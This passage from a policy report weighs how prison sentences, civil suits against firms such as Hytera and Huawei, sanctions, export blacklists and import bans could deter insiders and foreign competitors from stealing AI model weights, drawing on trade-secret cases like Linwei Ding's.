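Ding's sentence wasn't unusual for an engineer who takes secrets to a new job. Xiaolang Zhang was sentenced to four months after he downloaded a 25-page Apple document with drawings of a circuit board for a self-driving car while preparing to join a Chinese start-up (Bloomberg Law, *Ex-Apple Engineer Sentenced to 4 Months for Trade Secrets Theft*, 2024). Peter Kisang Kim was sentenced to eight months after he took trade secrets from the chip company Broadcom and consulted them while working for a start-up based in China (Justice Department, *Former Broadcom Engineer Sentenced To Eight Months In Prison*). Hao Zhang, a professor at Tianjin University, stole wireless-filter technology from American chip companies. Anthony Levandowski took self-driving-car secrets when he left Google and ended up at Uber.

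Two cases with longer sentences involved more sensitive material. Chenguang Gong stole technology for detecting missile launches, according to the Justice Department's *Bay Area Man Sentenced to Nearly 4 Years in Prison*. Peter Williams, who ran a hacking-tools business owned by the defence contractor L3Harris, sold at least eight exploits (code that takes advantage of software flaws) to a Russian broker. None of these thefts involved model weights.

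The table applies each prison term to the engineer in the earlier example, who counts a year in prison as a $500,000 loss and has a 5% chance of conviction. It leaves out discounting, fines and the damage to the engineer's career.

| Insider | Prison sentence | Expected prison cost to the example engineer |
|---|---|---|
| Xiaolang Zhang | 120 days | $8,000 |
| Peter Kisang Kim | 8 months | $17,000 |
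| Linwei Ding | 1 year less a day | $25,000 |
| Hao Zhang | 18 months | $38,000 |
| Anthony Levandowski | 18 months (later pardoned) | $38,000 |
| Chenguang Gong | 46 months | $96,000 |
| Peter Williams | 87 months | $181,000 |

Judges could therefore punish insiders much more severely under existing law. Williams pleaded guilty to two counts of ordinary trade-secret theft, each with a maximum of ten years, and received by far the longest sentence in the table. Hao Zhang was convicted of economic espionage and received 18 months. The offence seems to have mattered less than what the thief took and how much damage followed. If Congress wants longer sentences for weight theft, it would probably achieve more by changing how judges calculate the loss than by raising a maximum that they rarely approach.

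Levandowski's case shows how hard it is to deter others with a prison sentence. In the *United States' Sentencing Memo* (2020), Justice Department prosecutors asked for 27 months, partly for deterrence. Judge William Alsup imposed 18 months, a $95,000 fine and $756,499 in restitution, and called the offense "the biggest trade secret crime I have ever seen", according to the Justice Department. A trade-secrets lawyer told Fortune (2020) that it was the most-watched case of its kind in a very long time. President Trump pardoned Levandowski in January 2021, before he had served any of his prison term.

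Ding was working at Google in August 2020, when Alsup sentenced Levandowski, and he began talking to the recruiter in China that same month. Less than two years later he was copying files. If well-publicised sentences deter people, Google's engineers should have been among the first deterred. Ding's decision is some evidence against the idea that engineers pay close attention to sentences, but it can't show how many of his colleagues Levandowski's sentence deterred, because nobody records the thefts that people decide against.

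Courts can impose some consequences much faster than a prison sentence. The former OpenAI engineer accused over the hidden recorder is already in custody awaiting trial, whereas Ding remained free even after being convicted.

Civil courts can move quickly too. In August 2025 xAI, Elon Musk's AI company, sued a departing engineer whom it accused of taking secrets about its Grok model to a new job at OpenAI. Within about a week, a judge temporarily barred the engineer from working on generative AI at OpenAI. xAI also sued OpenAI. In February 2026 a judge dismissed an early version of that complaint because it didn't adequately allege wrongdoing by OpenAI, but allowed xAI to amend it. An order that keeps an engineer out of a new job removes much of the reason for stealing, but courts that granted such orders too readily would also delay honest job changes.

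### Why insiders steal, and when

The best-known research on insider theft comes from Carnegie Mellon University's CERT programme, which has collected cases since the early 2000s. In 2011 Moore, Cappelli and colleagues at CERT described two common patterns. In one, an employee who feels entitled to work they helped create takes it to a new job, mostly acting alone. In the other, an ambitious leader persuades colleagues to help steal material for a larger project, such as a rival business. Many thieves took at least some material within a month of leaving, so CERT advised employers to check what people copy shortly before and after they resign.

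These findings are biased because CERT can study only thefts that someone discovered. If employers look hardest at people who have just resigned, they will find more thefts around resignations and miss more thefts at other times.

Ding fits the first pattern only in part. He told the FBI that he took confidential notes only for his career, in an interview that the judge later excluded from the trial because agents hadn't read him his rights. Someone who thinks of the files as their own may never consider the sentence for stealing them. But Ding had told Rongshu's chairman that Google's documents were subject to confidentiality requirements, so he seems to have known that he was breaking the rules.

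His timing was also unusual, as he resigned in December 2023, eight months after the last of the uploads that led to his theft convictions. Checking his activity in his final month would have been too late to keep those files inside Google. The first upload coincided with a job interview, which an employer can't see, so a company that guards weights has to watch for unusual copying all the time.

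### Which insiders a longer sentence could move

An opportunist takes files because they are within reach and might be useful one day. A longer maximum sentence would probably have almost no effect on someone who gives the theft so little thought. A reminder at the exit interview that the company logs every copy could work better, because it makes getting caught seem more likely when the person is tempted. Weights are also awkward to take on impulse because of their size and the chips needed to run them.

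The founder of a rival company is probably the most sensitive to a longer sentence. Founders plan ahead, often have lawyers, and couldn't run a business that needs them while in prison. A rough calculation shows how much the sentence could matter. The incubator that backed Ding normally invests $300,000 for a 7% stake, which values a start-up at about $4.3 million. Ding could have founded a company without Google's files, so only part of that value would be a gain from the theft. Suppose that gain was $1 million, that a founder counts each year in prison as a $500,000 loss, and that a conviction also brings $190,000 in restitution.

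With Ding's one-year sentence, conviction would cost this founder $690,000, so the theft would pay even if conviction were certain. With Gong's 46 months, the cost would be about $2.1 million, and the theft would stop paying once the chance of conviction reached 47%. With Williams's 87 months, that threshold would fall to 26%. Losing a career as well would lower the threshold in all three cases.

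So longer sentences could deter some founders, but only if companies caught far more thefts than in the 5% example. Longer sentences would do little to stop a founder who expected to be abroad before anyone noticed the theft, as Ding very nearly was.

Recruited agents sometimes take enormous risks for little money. Jinchao Wei, a sailor in the US Navy, sold national defence information to a Chinese intelligence officer for $12,000 and was sentenced to 200 months in prison, according to the Justice Department's *U.S. Navy Sailor Sentenced to More Than 16 Years*. Wei's crime was espionage, which the law can punish far more heavily than trade-secret theft. The threat of a long sentence may have deterred other sailors, but it didn't deter Wei.

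Harsher penalties are even less useful against coercion. If a foreign intelligence service threatens an engineer's relatives, the engineer may be more afraid for them than of prison. A harsher sentence can even help the service keep control of the engineer, who has more to lose by confessing after the first theft. Giving coerced employees a confidential way to report the threats and a credible promise of leniency would probably do more to prevent theft than adding ten years to the maximum sentence.

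An ideological leaker might publish weights out of a belief that powerful AI should belong to everyone. Some leakers would accept prison for doing this. Others would not, but current law may not apply to them as clearly as it does to a thief who sells the weights. § 1832 requires an intent to benefit someone economically, and a leaker could argue that they had none. If the leaker wasn't helping a foreign government and had authorised access to the files, § 1831 and the hacking statute probably wouldn't apply either.

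Prosecutors could argue that free weights obviously benefit the companies that download them, and a jury might agree. If that argument failed, a longer sentence under § 1832 would make no difference. A narrow offence of knowingly publishing a frontier developer's private weights would be a clearer threat to leakers than a longer sentence for an offence that may not apply. It would need to leave room for whistleblowers to report dangers without releasing the model.

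## Prosecuting and suing foreign companies

Police can arrest an engineer in California who copies model weights, but the offshore competitor that buys them may have no staff, offices or money in the United States. Two long cases against Chinese equipment makers, neither involving model weights, show what American courts can do about such a company. Hytera stole source code and technical documents for two-way radios. Huawei stood trial over router source code and a phone-testing robot, among other things.

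### Getting a company into court

A foreign company can be sued in the United States only if it has enough dealings there to make the suit fair, a requirement called personal jurisdiction. Selling products in the United States or hacking a server there is usually enough. A company that buys stolen weights from a broker and serves only customers in its own country could plausibly argue that it has no such dealings.

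The law also has to cover what the company did abroad, which American statutes normally don't. Section 1837 of the U.S. Code's trade-secret chapter, *Applicability to conduct outside the United States* (2019), makes an exception. It extends the chapter to foreign conduct by American citizens, permanent residents and organisations, and by anyone else if "an act in furtherance of the offense was committed in the United States".

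If a competitor hires an insider in San Francisco or hacks a server in Virginia, the copying is probably an act in the United States that furthered the crime. Such an act would be harder to show if the thief copied the weights from a data centre in Europe or the Gulf. A company that bought a copy long after the theft could also argue that the insider's act in America furthered the insider's crime and not the company's.

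The plaintiff or prosecutor must then deliver legal papers to the company. For a civil suit against a company in China, this normally means sending translated documents through the Chinese Justice Ministry under the Hague Service Convention, which can take many months. American judges sometimes allow a quicker route, such as serving the company's American lawyers. Serving foreign companies was harder for prosecutors before December 2016, because federal rules required them to mail a criminal summons to an address in the United States. They can now use any method that gives the company notice, but they still can't force it to appear in court. Unlike a civil court, which can enter a default judgment against an absent company, a criminal court can't convict one by default.

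The best evidence is usually on the company's own computers. Under China's Data Security Law of 2021, companies need official approval to give foreign courts data stored in China, and American lawyers generally can't question witnesses there. Prosecutors therefore rely heavily on former employees and on evidence that people carry across borders. In the Huawei case, the judge let prosecutors use four laptops and two recordings involving employees, according to Law360's *USA v. Huawei Technologies Co., LTD*.

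Finally, the company must have known the material was stolen or, in a civil case, at least had reason to know. A competitor caught with stolen weights might claim it had trained the model itself. Comparing the files would probably settle that, since separately trained models don't end up with the same billions of numbers, but the owner would first have to obtain the competitor's file.

### Motorola v. Hytera

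In 2006 Hytera, a company in Shenzhen, was struggling to develop a digital two-way radio. According to the *Memorandum Opinion and Order* (2025) of the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of Illinois, Hytera's chief executive then personally recruited an engineer from Motorola's Malaysian office, offering shares later worth $2.5 million. Two more engineers followed, one of whom secretly worked for both companies at once, and those two downloaded more than 10,000 documents.

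The radios that Hytera launched between 2010 and 2014 worked like Motorola's, and their software had the same small coding errors in the same places. Hytera's engineers had also shared Motorola's documents with each other, sometimes after replacing Motorola's logo with Hytera's, so it would be hard for the company to claim that it didn't know where the documents came from.

Motorola Solutions, an American radio maker, sued in March 2017. In February 2020, after a trial of three and a half months, a jury awarded the company $764.6 million. The judge later reduced the award to $543.7 million.

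On appeal, Hytera admitted the theft but contested the damages. The engineers had taken the files in Malaysia, and Hytera had sold the radios all over the world. But it had also shown them at American trade shows, and in July 2024 the Court of Appeals for the Seventh Circuit decided that this satisfied § 1837. Motorola could therefore recover damages for all foreign sales that involved the stolen secrets, as Mintz's *Trade Secret Thieves Beware* (2024) explains. It didn't have to link each sale to something Hytera had done in the United States, according to Faegre Drinker's *Seventh Circuit Confirms Extraterritorial Reach of the Defend Trade Secrets Act*.

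The appeals court upheld $407.4 million in trade-secret damages. Urgent Communications' *Federal appeals court reduces Hytera payment to Motorola Solutions, permanent-injunction consideration* divides this into $135.8 million in compensation and $271.6 million in punitive damages, the maximum two-to-one ratio. The judges sent another $136.3 million in copyright damages back to be reduced, because copyright law entitled Motorola to much less for sales abroad.

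By the same logic, a competitor that trained its next product on stolen weights and promoted it at one American conference could owe damages on its sales in Asia and Europe. Transnational Litigation Blog's *More Thoughts on the Seventh Circuit's Motorola Decision* (2024) criticises the judges for applying a rule from the criminal statute to civil suits so readily, given the Supreme Court's concerns about applying American law abroad. The text of § 1837 favours the judges, since it covers the whole chapter and Congress put the provision for civil suits in that chapter. The Supreme Court declined to hear Hytera's appeal in February 2025, so the ruling binds only federal courts in Illinois, Indiana and Wisconsin, but most leading American AI developers are in California.

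### Collecting the money

Two of Hytera's American subsidiaries went into bankruptcy in the year of the verdict. Motorola asked for a permanent ban on sales of the radios, but the judge refused in December 2020, citing the difficulty of a worldwide ban during the pandemic. Hytera instead had to pay a royalty of $80.32 on each radio and $378.16 on each repeater, a device that extends a radio's range. Hytera made its first royalty payment only after the court held it in contempt in August 2023, according to Motorola Solutions' *Hytera Continues to Use Stolen Trade Secrets*.

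By then Hytera was selling a redesigned range of radios, the H-Series, and the two companies were fighting in American and Chinese courts over whether the new radios still used the stolen secrets. In March 2024 the American judge ordered Hytera to drop its Chinese lawsuit. Eight days later, after Hytera had failed to do so, the judge imposed a daily fine and a worldwide ban on certain H-Series products. The appeal court suspended both penalties two weeks after that, according to Motorola Solutions' *Commitments and Contingencies*.

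In August 2025 the district court found that the H-Series was "substantially the same product" as the old radios. It held Hytera in contempt again and ordered it to pay about $70 million in royalties and interest. Hytera appealed. At a hearing in July 2026, the appeal judges seemed unsure that the contempt finding was right, according to Law360's *7th Circ. Questions Contempt On Hytera Radio Redesign*. An AI company that used stolen weights to develop a successor model could similarly dispute how much of the original remained.

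Most of the money arrived much later than the verdict. Wolf (2026), in *Motorola Solutions Recovers $232 Million From Hytera*, sets out the sums by year, which divide as follows:

| Year | Paid towards the judgment | Royalties received |
|---|---|---|
| 2022 | $15 million | None |
| 2023 | None | None |
| 2024 | None | $61 million |
| 2025 | $157 million | Negligible |
| First half of 2026 | $60 million | None reported |
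| Total | $232 million | $61 million |

The $232 million is 57% of the trade-secret damages that the appeals court upheld, ignoring interest, and 30% of what the jury awarded. Motorola collected nearly all of it while Hytera was awaiting sentencing in a parallel criminal case, in which it had pleaded guilty in January 2025. The timing suggests that the prosecution helped Motorola collect, although the Supreme Court had also just ended Hytera's main appeal.

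In March 2026, the judge put Hytera on probation for five years and ordered it to pay Motorola $100 million that year and every year after until it pays off the civil judgment, according to Motorola Solutions' *Form 10-Q* (2026). A company that breaks its probation can face a new sentence, which is a stronger threat than a creditor's demand for payment. Hytera must also pay the government a $50 million fine. The judge found that the theft had cost Motorola $214 million in profits but ordered no extra restitution because Hytera's civil payments had already covered that loss, according to the U.S. Department of Justice's *Chinese Telecommunications Company Fined $50 Million*. Motorola has appealed.

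Individuals have mostly escaped punishment. Prosecutors charged seven Hytera employees in 2021. One pleaded guilty and agreed to cooperate, and courts have issued arrest warrants for the other six, according to the Chicago Sun-Times' *Motorola Solutions seeking hundreds of millions in restitution from Chinese company* (2026).

So American courts can make a Chinese company pay hundreds of millions of dollars, but that prospect probably would not have stopped this theft. At a 10% discount rate, the $293 million that Hytera paid between 2022 and mid-2026 was worth only about $59 million in 2008, when the engineers were downloading the files. That figure excludes Hytera's legal fees, any business it lost and the debt it still owes. According to Shao's *Hytera ordered to pay $50 million in US trade secret case*, Hytera says its operations are recovering as it expands in Europe, the Asia-Pacific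 region and Latin America.

### The Huawei verdict

Huawei is a far larger company, and its case has taken even longer. On 24 November 2026, a federal jury in Brooklyn convicted it and three affiliates on 10 of 12 counts. The charges included bank fraud, wire fraud, sanctions violations and conspiracy to steal trade secrets, according to *Huawei convicted in US as Chinese tech giant emerges as Nvidia rival* (Frank, 2026). The jury acquitted Huawei of conspiracy to obstruct justice and of racketeering conspiracy, the most serious charge, which would have treated the company as a criminal enterprise.

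*Chinese tech giant Huawei is guilty of conspiracy to steal trade secrets* (Sisak and Neumeister, 2026) reports prosecutors' allegations that Huawei sold routers containing source code copied from a competitor, that someone working for it slipped into a rival's trade-show booth to photograph circuits, and that a worker removed a robotic arm from a competitor's laboratory to measure it.

Huawei plans to appeal. Its lawyers say that prosecutors falsely presented isolated wrongdoing by a few of its more than 200,000 employees as a grand conspiracy, and that much of the supposedly secret material was already public. They also point out that Huawei recalled the routers sold in the United States when the copied code was discovered. Huawei said the racketeering acquittal "vindicates our consistent position over the past eight years", as quoted in Inquisitr's *Jury clears Huawei of racketeering but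 convicts it of bank fraud* (2026).

The copied router code dates from more than two decades before the verdict. Prosecutors first charged Huawei in early 2019 and added most of the trade-secret allegations in 2020. In July 2025 the judge refused to dismiss 13 of the 16 counts then in the case, according to JURIST's *US federal judge rejects bid to dismiss criminal charges against Huawei* (2025). Nine months later prosecutors streamlined the charges, and the judge moved the trial from June to September 2026, according to Bishop's *Huawei's Long-Awaited NY RICO Trial Moved To Fall* (2026). Sentencing is due in September 2027, and appeals will probably follow.

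Huawei could have to pay billions of dollars, but the convictions also cover bank fraud and sanctions violations, so a large total wouldn't necessarily show that courts punish technology theft heavily. Huawei owed no damages in an earlier civil case. Evertiq's *Federal Court* (2019) reports that a Texas jury found in 2019 that Huawei had misappropriated technology from the chip start-up Cnex but hadn't benefited from it.

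Cases this slow are also a problem for proposals to increase penalties. The Constitution doesn't let Congress increase the punishment for a crime after someone has committed it, so a new maximum would apply only to future thefts. If a competitor stole weights in 2027 and its case took as long as Huawei's took from first charge to sentencing, it would not be sentenced until around 2036, even if prosecutors charged it immediately. Until a case like that finished, other companies would have no example of the new penalty.

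### Executives within reach

The action that hurt Huawei fastest was the arrest of its finance chief, Meng Wanzhou. Canadian police detained her in 2018 at the request of the United States, which accused her of misleading a bank about Huawei's business in Iran. Executives who are safe at home can therefore still be arrested when they travel. But Meng returned to China in 2021 as part of a prisoner swap that freed two Canadians, and American prosecutors dropped her case. A company whose government will bargain for its executives can expect some protection that an ordinary engineer can't.

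Arrest also threatens the manager who orders a theft personally, unlike a fine on the company. That manager may get a promotion or valuable shares within a year or two, while shareholders pay the damages more than a decade later. An arrest warrant could matter more than doubling the company's fine to a manager who wants to travel, own property abroad or send children to an American university, though it would matter much less to one who never planned to leave the country.

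### Worldwide sellers and home-market companies

An American judgment is most powerful against a company that wants to keep doing business in places where courts will enforce it. Motorola pursued Hytera in Germany, Australia and Britain as well as the United States, and a British court froze some of its assets in 2021, according to Motorola Solutions' *Legal Actions Against Hytera*. American civil judgments are much harder to enforce in China, which has no enforcement treaty with the United States. Chinese courts have recognised a few, but they can refuse to enforce punitive damages.

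Suppose two competitors each gain $300 million by stealing a model, and each faces a 20% chance of having to pay $600 million nine years later. The first sells AI services worldwide. It has $200 million of assets that courts could seize and foreign business worth $800 million that it would lose by refusing to pay, so the most it could lose is $1 billion. The second serves only its home market and has $10 million abroad. With a 10% discount rate, their expected penalties are:

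| Judgment | Worldwide seller | Home-market company |
|---|---|---|
| $600 million after nine years | $51 million | $0.8 million |
| $1.2 billion after nine years | $85 million | $0.8 million |
| $600 million after three years | $90 million | $1.5 million |

For the worldwide seller, getting the original judgment after three years instead of nine raises the expected penalty slightly more than doubling the judgment would. At a 20% chance of punishment, the theft is still profitable with either change. With the three-year delay, it would become unprofitable once that chance reached about 67%, but with the original nine-year delay it would be profitable even if punishment were certain.

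The home-market company can almost ignore both changes. A company can also move towards that position when the United States shuts it out, because it then has less Western business for an American court to threaten. Huawei hasn't been able to sell equipment to American carriers for years, and Canada and Britain have restricted it too, but it does robust business elsewhere and has become an important Chinese alternative to Nvidia.

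Delay is an even bigger problem with weights than with radios. Hytera sold radios based on Motorola's design for years, whereas a stolen frontier model may be only about a year ahead of free ones. A U.S. court could reduce the thief's gain by stopping sales of the model in that first year, but a company that runs the model on its own servers for customers in its own country could ignore the order. To put pressure on that company, the United States would have to threaten to cut off something it needs from abroad, probably chips.

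## Sanctions, export blacklists and import bans

The United States can cut a foreign company off from American banks, chips or customers without a criminal conviction. Three such tools could be used against a competitor that benefits from stolen weights. The Protecting American Intellectual Property Act, in force since January 2023, provides for sanctions against foreign people and companies involved in trade-secret theft. The Entity List restricts exports to the companies on it, and an exclusion order stops a company's goods at the US border.

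| | Sanctions under the Act | Entity List | Exclusion order |
|---|---|---|---|
| Legal test | Knowingly taking part in, benefiting from or supporting significant theft of American trade secrets that poses a significant threat to the country | Reasonable cause to believe that a company has acted, or may well act, against US national security or foreign policy | Unfair competition in importing goods, such as using stolen secrets to make them, that injures or threatens an American industry |
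| Who decides | The President, through the State and Treasury Departments | A committee of officials from Commerce, State, Defense, Energy and sometimes Treasury | The US International Trade Commission, subject to a presidential veto within 60 days |
| What it cuts off | American banks, investors and business partners | American goods, software and technology | The American market for the goods |
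| How a target gets off | A waiver, a successful petition, or the Act's expiry in January 2030 | A unanimous committee vote, although a majority is enough to add a company | A settlement, a redesigned product, or a request to the Commission to lift the order |

### Sanctions for trade-secret theft

Under the Act's text in the U.S. Code, the government has to show much less than it would in a criminal trial. A company acts "knowingly" if it should have known about the theft. The clause on people who gave the theft significant financial or other support doesn't mention knowledge. After identifying a company, the President must impose at least five of twelve listed sanctions or waive them in the national interest. The company's chief executive and directors can face sanctions personally.

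The Act applies only to foreigners, and only to thefts since 5 January 2023. It counts permanent residents and anyone in the United States as Americans, so it couldn't have applied to Linwei Ding himself.

Nobody used the law for more than three years. The first sanctions came on 24 February 2026, according to Steptoe's *The Trump Administration Targets Trade Secret Theft* and King & Spalding's *U.S. Sanctions Foreign Companies and Executive for Brokering Trade Secrets* (2026). They targeted Operation Zero, the Russian broker that bought eight stolen exploits from Peter Williams. It had paid him $1.3 million in cryptocurrency, according to the U.S. State Department's *Designation Of Russia-Based Zero-Day Exploits Broker And Affiliates* (2026). The State Department also sanctioned the broker's owner and a company he had set up in the United Arab Emirates.

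The Treasury sanctioned all three on the same day under an older executive order on malicious cyber activity, so the Act probably added little to their punishment. But that order covers only thefts carried out through computers. Steptoe points out that the Act applies however the thief got the secret, which would matter if an engineer carried weights out of the building on a drive.

### The fund behind Ding's company

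On 19 October 2026 the State Department sanctioned five Chinese entities under the Act for their connection to Ding, whose theft did not involve weights. According to IANS's *US sanctions five Chinese firms over AI theft* (2026), the department sanctioned Ding's start-up, Zhisuan, for knowingly taking part in or benefiting from the theft, and MiraclePlus, the Beijing incubator that bought a stake in Zhisuan, for supporting it. The other three were two funds that MiraclePlus managed and a company that one of those funds owned.

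The sanctions freeze the entities' property within US reach and bar Americans from dealing with them, except to import goods. They also restrict bank loans, transfers, currency transactions and investment, according to *Protecting American Intellectual Property Act of 2022 (PAIPA) Designations* (2026), the notice from OFAC, the Treasury office that runs American sanctions. Operation Zero had received the same five measures. A licence gives Americans until 19 January 2027 to wind down their business with MiraclePlus and its affiliates, but it doesn't cover Zhisuan.

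MiraclePlus is a more interesting target than Zhisuan, which had little left to lose after its founder's conviction. MiraclePlus had put seed money into Zhisuan, whose founder advertised what he could copy from his employer. EconoTimes' *U.S. Sanctions Five Chinese Entities Over Google Trade-Secret Theft* (2026) notes that the finding doesn't establish that MiraclePlus itself took anything from Google. Other investors now have a reason to ask founders where their technology came from, and an insider who can't find a backer has less reason to steal.

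The sanctions' effect on MiraclePlus is harder to judge. Both listed funds are denominated in yuan, so they probably depend less on American banks than dollar funds would. The Treasury usually extends blocking sanctions to companies in which sanctioned parties own at least half, and MiraclePlus normally takes 7% of a start-up. Most of its start-ups should therefore not be blocked, though American investors may still avoid them.

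These sanctions were also slow, coming almost three years after Ding's last known download in December 2023. The Act doesn't require a conviction, but both times the government waited until it had convicted the insider. If it keeps waiting, sanctions will be no more certain than a conviction.

China's commerce ministry expressed "firm opposition" and promised unspecified "necessary measures", according to ABC News' *Beijing blasts US sanctions on 5 Chinese firms tied to ex-Google engineer* (2026). It had made a similar promise in July, when American officials were threatening sanctions over distillation. Xinhua's *China urges U.S. to stop threatening sanctions against Chinese AI firms* (2026) quotes a ministry spokesperson saying nearly 200 American start-ups had asked Washington not to cut off their access to Chinese open models.

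China has its own sanctions list but uses it cautiously, according to WilmerHale's *China Tightens Sanctions and Trade Restrictions Amid US-China Trade Ceasefire* (2026). Beijing added 113 entities in 2024 and only 39 parties in 2025, mostly defence companies with no civilian sales in China. It would probably retaliate mildly if the US sanctioned five small or obscure entities. Sanctions on one of China's leading AI developers could provoke much stronger retaliation, which any American president would have to weigh before imposing them.

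### What blacklisting did to Fujian Jinhua

The Entity List has a longer record. Its clearest use in a trade-secret dispute was against Fujian Jinhua, a state-backed Chinese company that American prosecutors accused of obtaining memory-chip designs stolen from the American chipmaker Micron. In 2018 Jinhua's $6 billion plant was within months of full-scale production of DRAM, the working memory in computers and phones, according to Air Freight News.

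On 30 October the Commerce Department put Jinhua on the list. Sending it any item covered by American export rules then required a licence, which officials would refuse by default, according to the International Trade Compliance Update. The Bureau of Industry and Security (2018), the Commerce agency that keeps the list, exempted only shipments already on their way. Jinhua could no longer buy the chipmaking equipment it needed, and American and European suppliers and engineers left the city.

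Prosecutors announced criminal charges two days later. In February 2024, after a trial without a jury, a judge acquitted Jinhua because prosecutors had failed to prove that it misappropriated Micron's data, according to Bloomberg's *Chinese chip maker cleared of spying charges*. Jinhua's Taiwanese partner, UMC, had pleaded guilty to trade-secret theft in 2020 and paid a $60 million fine, so there was a theft, but the government couldn't prove Jinhua's part in it. The acquittal didn't take Jinhua off the Entity List, and Sinolytics' *China's DRAM makers find opportunity as global memory supply stays tight* describes Jinhua's development as largely halted.

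A criminal fine could hardly have done as much damage as the listing, and it would have come at least five years later. But the U.S. Department of Commerce's *Addition of Fujian Jinhua Integrated Circuit Company, Ltd* (2018) formally justified the listing by the threat that Jinhua's future output, probably based on American technology, posed to American suppliers, rather than as punishment for theft. The listing was closer to denial than to punishment, because Commerce stopped Jinhua from turning the disputed designs into products.

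It is much less clear whether the Jinhua listing deterred anyone else. In 2019 Nikkei reported that CXMT, a Chinese DRAM maker founded in 2016, had redesigned its chips to rely less on American technology, which suggests that it had noticed what happened to Jinhua. But a company that relies less on American technology can still steal, and it is harder to threaten with a listing. South Korean prosecutors have since charged former Samsung employees with taking memory-chip secrets to CXMT. Some of the alleged copying began before the Jinhua listing, so those cases don't show whether the listing deterred theft.

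CXMT has meanwhile done very well. The Flanders-China Chamber of Commerce's *Chinese DRAM maker CXMT only one to achieve mass production* puts its chips about one generation behind the leading foreign ones. As of June 2026, the United States had held off blacklisting CXMT and more than 100 other Chinese companies, some of which officials had flagged as security risks, according to a Reuters report relayed by AppleMagazine. A manager in the industry could reasonably conclude that blacklisting is devastating, but that whether it happens depends heavily on the state of trade talks.

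The Jinhua episode is also a poor guide to how blacklisting would affect a company that steals weights. Jinhua had designs but still needed years of deliveries from a few foreign toolmakers before it could sell much. A competitor that steals weights may already own enough chips to run the model. In that case, blacklisting would limit how many customers it could serve and how fast it could train a successor, but would not stop it from running the stolen model on those chips.

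### Stopping goods at the border

The U.S. International Trade Commission issues exclusion orders under section 337 of the Tariff Act of 1930. It acts against goods, so it doesn't need jurisdiction over the foreign company that made them, and it usually decides within about a year and a half. It can't award damages.

In *TianRui v. International Trade Commission* (2011), a federal appeals court decided that the Commission can ban imports made with stolen trade secrets even if the theft took place entirely abroad. Amsted, an American maker of steel railway wheels, had licensed a secret manufacturing process to a Chinese foundry. TianRui, a rival, hired nine of the foundry's employees, obtained the process from them and made wheels for the American market. The court voted two to one to uphold the ban on importing those wheels.

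The majority reasoned that the Commission was regulating imports, which did the same harm in the United States wherever the theft took place. The dissenting judge objected that Congress hadn't clearly extended American trade-secret law to conduct in China. Under the ruling, if a thief copied a developer's weights in Europe and shipped goods to the United States, the developer wouldn't need to show the act on American soil that § 1837 requires.

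The threat of an import ban can be very effective against a company that needs the American market. LG Chem, a South Korean battery maker, complained to the Commission in April 2019 that its rival SK Innovation had hired LG employees to get LG's secrets. A judge found against SK by default because it had destroyed evidence. In February 2021 the Commission banned imports of SK's electric-car batteries and their components for ten years, with temporary exceptions for Ford and Volkswagen vehicles.

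The import ban threatened the $2.6 billion battery plant SK was building in Georgia, because the plant needed imported parts. In April, hours before the deadline for a presidential veto, SK agreed to pay LG 2 trillion won, about $1.8 billion. LG also had reason to settle, because President Biden might have vetoed the ban to protect jobs in Georgia.

The dispute at the Commission took two years, far less time than Motorola's case against Hytera. SK paid because it had contracts and a half-built factory in the United States. An AI company with only Chinese customers would not have that reason to pay.

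### Models delivered over the internet

The Commission's power covers "articles", and in *ClearCorrect v. International Trade Commission* (2015) the same appeals court held that electronic transmissions aren't articles. ClearCorrect, which made clear plastic dental braces, sent scans of patients' teeth from Texas to Pakistan, where staff designed digital models of the teeth's successive positions and sent them back. The company then printed the models in Texas and moulded the braces on them. A competitor said this infringed its patents, and the Commission ordered ClearCorrect to stop importing the digital files.

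The court overturned the order, again by two to one. The majority read "articles" as material things, partly because the statute provides for seizing and forfeiting goods at ports, which makes little sense for data transmissions. The dissenting judge thought Congress had written the law broadly enough to cover new forms of trade. The case concerned dental patents, but the decision depended on the meaning of "articles", a term that applies equally to trade-secret cases.

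A company that runs a stolen model on servers in Shenzhen and sends answers to customers in Chicago is therefore not importing articles, and neither is one that lets Americans download the weights. The Commission could probably exclude a phone, car, robot or hard drive that contains the stolen weights. But AI companies mostly sell access online, so exclusion orders currently don't cover the main way to profit from a stolen model in the American market.

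Congress could change the definition. But customs officers can't inspect internet traffic the way they inspect containers, so an amended law would have to rely on orders to American hosting companies, app stores and payment firms.

Blocking sanctions already fill part of this gap. The sanctions Act exempts imported goods but not online services, so an American business couldn't lawfully pay a blocked company for access to its model. It is less certain whether the sanctions bar free downloads, because the emergency-powers law behind them exempts information and publications, and developers would surely argue that this exemption covers published weights.

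### How often sanctions change behaviour

Most research on sanctions concerns governments. In the 2007 edition of *Economic Sanctions Reconsidered*, Hufbauer, Schott and colleagues examined about 200 cases since the First World War and judged about a third at least partly successful. The rate was about half when the demand was modest. The political scientist Robert Pape had reviewed the 40 successes in an earlier edition and accepted only five. He rejected the others mainly because he thought that military force, or the threat of it, had produced the outcome, or that the target had never really given in.

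Both counts may understate deterrence because they include only sanctions that were imposed. They would miss any case in which a government backed down after a threat alone. Judging the Protecting American Intellectual Property Act by its two uses has the same problem.

Research on companies is more directly relevant. The economists Daniel Ahn and Rodney Ludema compared Russian companies under Western sanctions with similar unsanctioned companies. The sanctioned companies did worse, but those of strategic importance to the Russian government suffered less, apparently because the government protected them. The Chinese government would have the same reason to protect a leading AI developer.

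An export ban can change a company's behavior quickly when the company can get it lifted by complying. In April 2018 the Commerce Department cut ZTE, a Chinese telecoms company, off from American exports for violating an earlier settlement over sales to Iran and North Korea. ZTE stopped its main operations within weeks. By July it had paid a $1 billion penalty, put another $400 million in escrow and replaced its board, and Commerce lifted the ban. Such a deal would be harder to reach over stolen weights, because nobody could verify that the company had deleted every copy.

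Targets can also evade these measures through affiliates. The U.S. State Department thinks the owner of Operation Zero probably set up his Emirati company partly to get around sanctions on Russian banks. For years the Entity List didn't automatically cover a listed company's subsidiaries. Commerce adopted a rule in September 2025 to cover those at least half owned by listed companies, then suspended it for a year that November as part of a trade truce with China. McGuire (2025), in testimony to a House committee that month, wanted the list to include every affiliate of China's leading chip companies, but warned that listing companies couldn't keep pace by itself. Weights make the problem worse because an AI developer can send a file to a new company within hours, while Jinhua couldn't move its factory to one overnight.

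### Companies with little left to lose

Some of the companies most able to use stolen weights are already on the Entity List, usually for reasons unrelated to theft. Commerce said it added a group of Chinese AI and computing organisations in 2025 to keep advanced computing from China's military, according to CyberScoop. Zhipu, the Chinese developer of the GLM models, has been on the list since January 2025.

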